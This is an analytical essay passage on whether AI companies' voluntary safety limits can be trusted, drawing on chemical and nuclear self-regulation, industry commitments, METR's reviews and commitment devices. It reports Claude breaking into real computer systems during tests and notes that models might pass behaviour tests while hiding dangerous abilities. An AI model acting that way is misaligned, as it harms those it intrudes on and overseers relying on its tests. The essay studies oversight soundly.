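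Anthropic's dispute with the department is harder to classify. A functionary that turns down a job isn't supervising anyone, so the refusal alone is acceptable. Trying to use a supplier's contract to decide how the state may watch its citizens comes closer to making policy. But Hussain and Moriarty's answer depends on a representative body being available to make that decision. Where Congress hasn't acted and campaign groups can't bind the department, excluding the company leaves the department to supervise itself. Their theory is more useful for working out which institutions a country should build than what a company should do before they exist.

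### What would make a private limit more acceptable

A company can still set limits in a way that leaves the public in charge. It should start by giving reasons that people who don't share its outlook can check. Anthropic told the department that removing its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which explains its conduct but can't be tested by an outsider. Its claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons is more useful, because a general could ask how often Claude mistakes a civilian for a soldier and in what conditions. Some of that evidence may have to stay secret, but the company could still show it to cleared officials and the relevant committees of Congress.

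Someone outside the company should also be able to review the limit. The department and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before use, so they could have worked with independent experts to examine Anthropic's claims about weapons. If they had found Claude reliable enough, Anthropic would have lost its strongest reason for the limit, and if they hadn't, Hegseth would have had a reason to accept it without relying on Amodei's word. The limit on mass surveillance would have to be reviewed in a congressional hearing or something similar, because no test can show whether mass surveillance is compatible with democracy.

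A company limit that fills a gap in the law should expire once the legislature fills that gap. Suppose Congress debated AI surveillance and allowed it with a judge's warrant. Anthropic could no longer argue that the law had not caught up. It might still decline the work as a matter of conscience, as a printer can decline a lawful pamphlet, but it would have to say so and accept losing the contract. If Congress instead passed a ban stricter than Anthropic's terms, the company would have to follow it. Companies could state in their policies which kind of law would end each limit. This would help to answer Ramos, because it would commit them in advance to treating their rules as temporary.

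An expiry clause means little unless the company is also ready to obey a law it dislikes. In June, Anthropic disagreed with the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but suspended both models. It has challenged the supply chain designations in court, which is consistent with accepting the law. A harder case would arise if the government used the Defense Production Act to demand Claude without restrictions and the courts upheld the order. Anthropic would then have to either comply or refuse openly and accept the penalty, and its engineers could resign. Secretly training the model to fail at the forbidden tasks would be much worse than either. It would put soldiers at risk and make Anthropic a saboteur, when Lin had found no evidence that it was one.

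## Whether voluntary restraint holds without enforcement

A company that has every right to limit its own technology may still drop the limit when it becomes expensive. The argument for self-restraint assumes that the company will keep it. Most of the AI industry's detailed safety promises date from 2023 or later, so older industries have a longer record of how well such promises last.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

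The American chemical industry lost much of its public support in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had expelled nobody for doing so.

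Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared companies inside and outside the Responsible Care programme, which had about 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They used the toxic-release reports that factories filed with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each factory's emissions from its size and type of product, and scored the factory by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

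Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed from the average by about 0.8. In a separate comparison of total emissions, the annual rate of improvement rose after the programme began by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

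The finding that members did worse than non-members is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it, but the data show no sign that joining made a company cleaner.

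King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined for the reputation and skipped the work. Membership made it harder for outsiders to tell careless companies from careful ones. The White House accord could have the same effect, since a company can sign it and then build weak controls.

Responsible Care did change, and by 2002 the industry had added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. He concludes that self-regulation works best with impartial checks and with pressure from campaigners or a credible threat of regulation.

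### Nuclear operators and INPO

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Like the chemical association, it had no legal authority over its members, as Congress's auditors noted in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). Yet Joseph Rees judged it a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of the institute. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and at most one a year by the late 1990s. The government had also tightened its own rules, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

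INPO inspects its members instead of asking them to grade themselves. Its teams include experienced staff from other plants, who know where an operator might hide a problem. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades, pressure from other chief executives and insurance rates among the reasons it works. A utility with a poor grade can pay more for insurance. Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insured.

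The utilities also had a financial reason to care about one another's plants. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than the plant's insurance covers. The utilities feared for their reputations too, because another meltdown might turn the public against every reactor.

The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine a utility or close its plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the commission INPO's assessment of a member, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The utilities could accept strict inspection from their peers partly because action by the commission would have been worse for them.

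This arrangement made oversight less open. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that staff will speak frankly. The campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 of INPO's reports and evaluations and compared them with the commission's. It concluded that the commission had failed to address problems INPO had found in all eight areas it examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*.

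Frontier AI has some of the conditions that helped INPO. There are only a few companies, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But AI companies don't insure one another, and they don't need licences that a regulator could revoke. They also compete much harder than utilities did. Regulation protected most utilities from competition in the 1980s, so engineers from one could inspect another's reactor without learning trade secrets that would help them take its customers. Anthropic would be unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers inspect its training methods. An AI version of INPO would therefore need inspectors who work for none of the developers, and a regulator that could act on what they found.

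### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect model weights, share information about risks and label AI-generated audio and images. The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

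The signatories accepted in writing that the commitments would apply until a law was passed, so they can't treat the lack of a law as a reason to stop. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments. In March 2025 a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed a page about them from its website. Until the company said it remained committed, outsiders had to guess whether the commitments still applied.

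*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed check on whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions for each of the 16 companies. Two people independently answered each question from material the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI scored 83 per cent (25 of 30), Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13.

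| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Test models for every type of risk listed | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

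All 16 companies kept the promise that also served as advertising, but few could show that they had kept the ones that cost money or exposed them to outside criticism. The labelling promise had the highest average score, 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had little to do to keep it.

The researchers counted silence as failure, though a company might have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. But they accepted what companies did publish without checking whether it was true. They also can't tell whether the commitments changed anything, because OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing. The scores are best read as a measure of how much the public can verify.

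At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise, and four joined them later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Almost none had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified what would make it pause, though pausing was the most demanding part of the promise.

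Companies have also published safety documents late. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it had honoured them, and the commitments were worded loosely enough for both sides to make a case.

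The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants much slower AI development, has a panel of experts grade companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The institute is not neutral, but the panel's ranking is broadly similar to the one that Wang and colleagues produced from documents.

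### What outsiders cannot see

Promises to pause are harder to check than promises to publish. Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, but the public never saw the original schedule. If the computers or data would not have been ready until January anyway, the delay involved no restraint. There is no evidence that this happened, but only someone with access to the company's plans could rule it out.

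A company also decides for itself when a model is safe enough. Ajeya Cotra of METR warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that discussion of auditing is more advanced than the science behind it. She points out that companies don't make standard claims about safety that someone could prove or disprove. A model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to pass such tests. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed rules, but nobody has agreed on the rules for showing that a model won't escape control.

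A company sometimes doesn't know what its own models have done. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff discovered in August, while gathering records to share with METR, that the search had missed some records, and then found a fourth break-in. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. The outside review helped even before the reviewers read anything, because Anthropic had to organise its evidence for them.

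A gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons lasted longer. The company disclosed in August that it had missed the gap for 11 months, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These filters are among the most expensive and sincere precautions any AI company has taken, so the lapse shows that a company can fully intend to keep a promise and still break it for most of a year.

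Finally, a company can change its promise. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause is the best-known case, but smaller changes also matter. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since the previous report. The revisions may have been improvements, but the company was changing the thresholds while assessing itself against them. Mowshowitz concludes that the policy depends on trust, since Anthropic can rewrite it at any time.

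Disclosure laws only partly solve this. If a state enforces the framework that a company files, the company has a reason to keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP to comply with California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker document, and that the document has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces.

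### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to do catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It says the models probably can't hide dangerous abilities, serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage from any misalignment that remained. The company nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

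In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers read the internal version of the report, including passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but worked from that document alone. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but couldn't check the company's records to see whether the evidence was complete.

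Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the withheld passages also suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

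The reassurance therefore weakens as the models improve. If a July model was safe because it couldn't do much harm, a stronger model trained in January may not be. For a company deciding whether to continue, METR's doubts about the methods matter more than its agreement with the rating.

Anthropic could veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to small clarifications and improvements. This is to the company's credit, but reviewers who know a client can veto their work may soften it without being asked. Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR's embedded team.

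Criticism from METR has had some effect, though METR has no power to enforce it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

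A harder disagreement followed in November, when METR's evaluators thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though they again agreed that the risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Cotra went further and said the threshold appeared to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR can publish this opinion, but only Anthropic can decide that its policy has been triggered.

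SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. In METR's defence, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*.

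The reviews are the best answer to the charge of bias, since a captured evaluator would be very unlikely to have written them. The point about access is much harder to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR is much less independent than they are.

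METR has tried one way to reduce a single company's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and none had a right to approve the report on the industry as a whole. A company that disliked the findings could refuse to take part next time, but its absence would be obvious. METR said that the exercise was not designed to hold companies firmly to account.

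### Shareholders and the people meant to resist them

Anthropic depended on investors long before it sold shares to the public in November. Since the listing, it also has a public share price, quarterly results to report, and many employees whose savings rise and fall with the stock. Its computing contracts also discourage a pause, because it must pay for most of that capacity even if it pauses.

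So far shareholders have not punished restraint. The share price rose on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. But investors may have seen a short delay as a sign of good management, and a few weeks of trading don't show how they would react to a year-long one. Anthropic's strategy also makes shareholder pressure harder to resist. After the White House accord, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the items on Calvin's list. Amodei has since accepted that this could have been handled better. Taken literally, the comment would make every commercial reason to stay ahead a safety reason too.

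Anthropic's main defence is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of its directors, so that shareholders alone could not replace a board that put safety first. But under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said this was a safeguard in case the experiment failed. It also makes the trust weakest when nearly all shareholders want the same thing, as they might if a long pause were destroying the value of their stock.

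The trust has not yet faced a public test of this kind. It had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trustees may have thought METR's work was enough. Outsiders can only guess whether the trustees would overrule management on something expensive until they do so.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation governs safety across the whole group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained assurances that this committee could halt a release and that directors would not consider shareholders' profits when making safety decisions. Those terms are stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because officials outside the company can object if OpenAI abandons them.

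The AI researcher Paul Christiano is a member of the committee. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he argues in his lectures, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), that developers should probably slow down now. His appointment makes the committee less likely to approve everything without question. But the committee's discussions aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped a model that executives wanted to release.

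### Devices that could make restraint hold

A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents breaking one's own promise. A person who wants to stop gambling might ask a casino to turn her away. This works only if she can't cancel the arrangement when she next wants to gamble, so the most useful thing to know about a commitment device is who can waive it.

| Device | What it adds | Who can waive it |
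|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Embarrassment if the company breaks it | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who can see plans and records | The company, by ending their access |
| Audits under the White House accord | A second opinion on the company's controls | The company, which faces no set penalty |
| Audits under Illinois law from 2028 | A legal duty to let auditors in | The state legislature, or Congress through preemption |
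| Contract | Damages or a court order | The other party |
| Deposit that a third party receives after a breach | An automatic financial loss | Nobody, if the terms allow no exceptions |
| Board committee or trust | A decision by people without shares | Its members, and whoever can rewrite its powers |

A contract is stronger than a policy because the company can't change it alone. Anthropic could sign a contract to maintain METR's access for five years, or one promising a large customer that it would not use a model before an audit. But the other party may agree to release the company from its promise, and a customer waiting for a faster model would probably do so gladly. The contract should therefore be with someone who gains nothing when the company moves faster.

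A company can make its promise of restraint more credible by putting money at stake. Suppose it promises not to train a model until evaluators have finished their checks, but would earn an extra $1 billion by starting early. It places a deposit with a trustee, who must give the money to a fund for victims of AI accidents if an arbitrator finds a breach. If outsiders would detect a breach only half the time, the deposit has to exceed $2 billion to make a breach unprofitable on average. If embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection to 90 per cent, a little over $1.1 billion is enough. Evaluators and penalties therefore work much better together than alone.

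The company should pay the deposit in advance, because American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the other party's loss, and a company in trouble might not be able to pay later. The money should not go to a rival or to the evaluator, who would then profit from finding a breach. A deposit is no use if the promise is too vague for an arbitrator to tell whether the company broke it.

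Frontier developers could afford to stake money on keeping their safety promises. Anthropic recently gave 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Amodei's defenders can fairly cite as a sign of sincerity. That stock would be worth $45 billion at the $900 billion valuation that the D.C. Circuit mentioned in September. If Anthropic can give away that much, it could also stake a small fraction of that amount on its own promises.

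A fixed deposit still won't deter a company if the prize is large enough. Two billion dollars would not stop a company that believed a few months' lead would decide who controlled the most powerful technology in history. Only someone able to halt the training run could stop it, and at present that means the company's board or a government.
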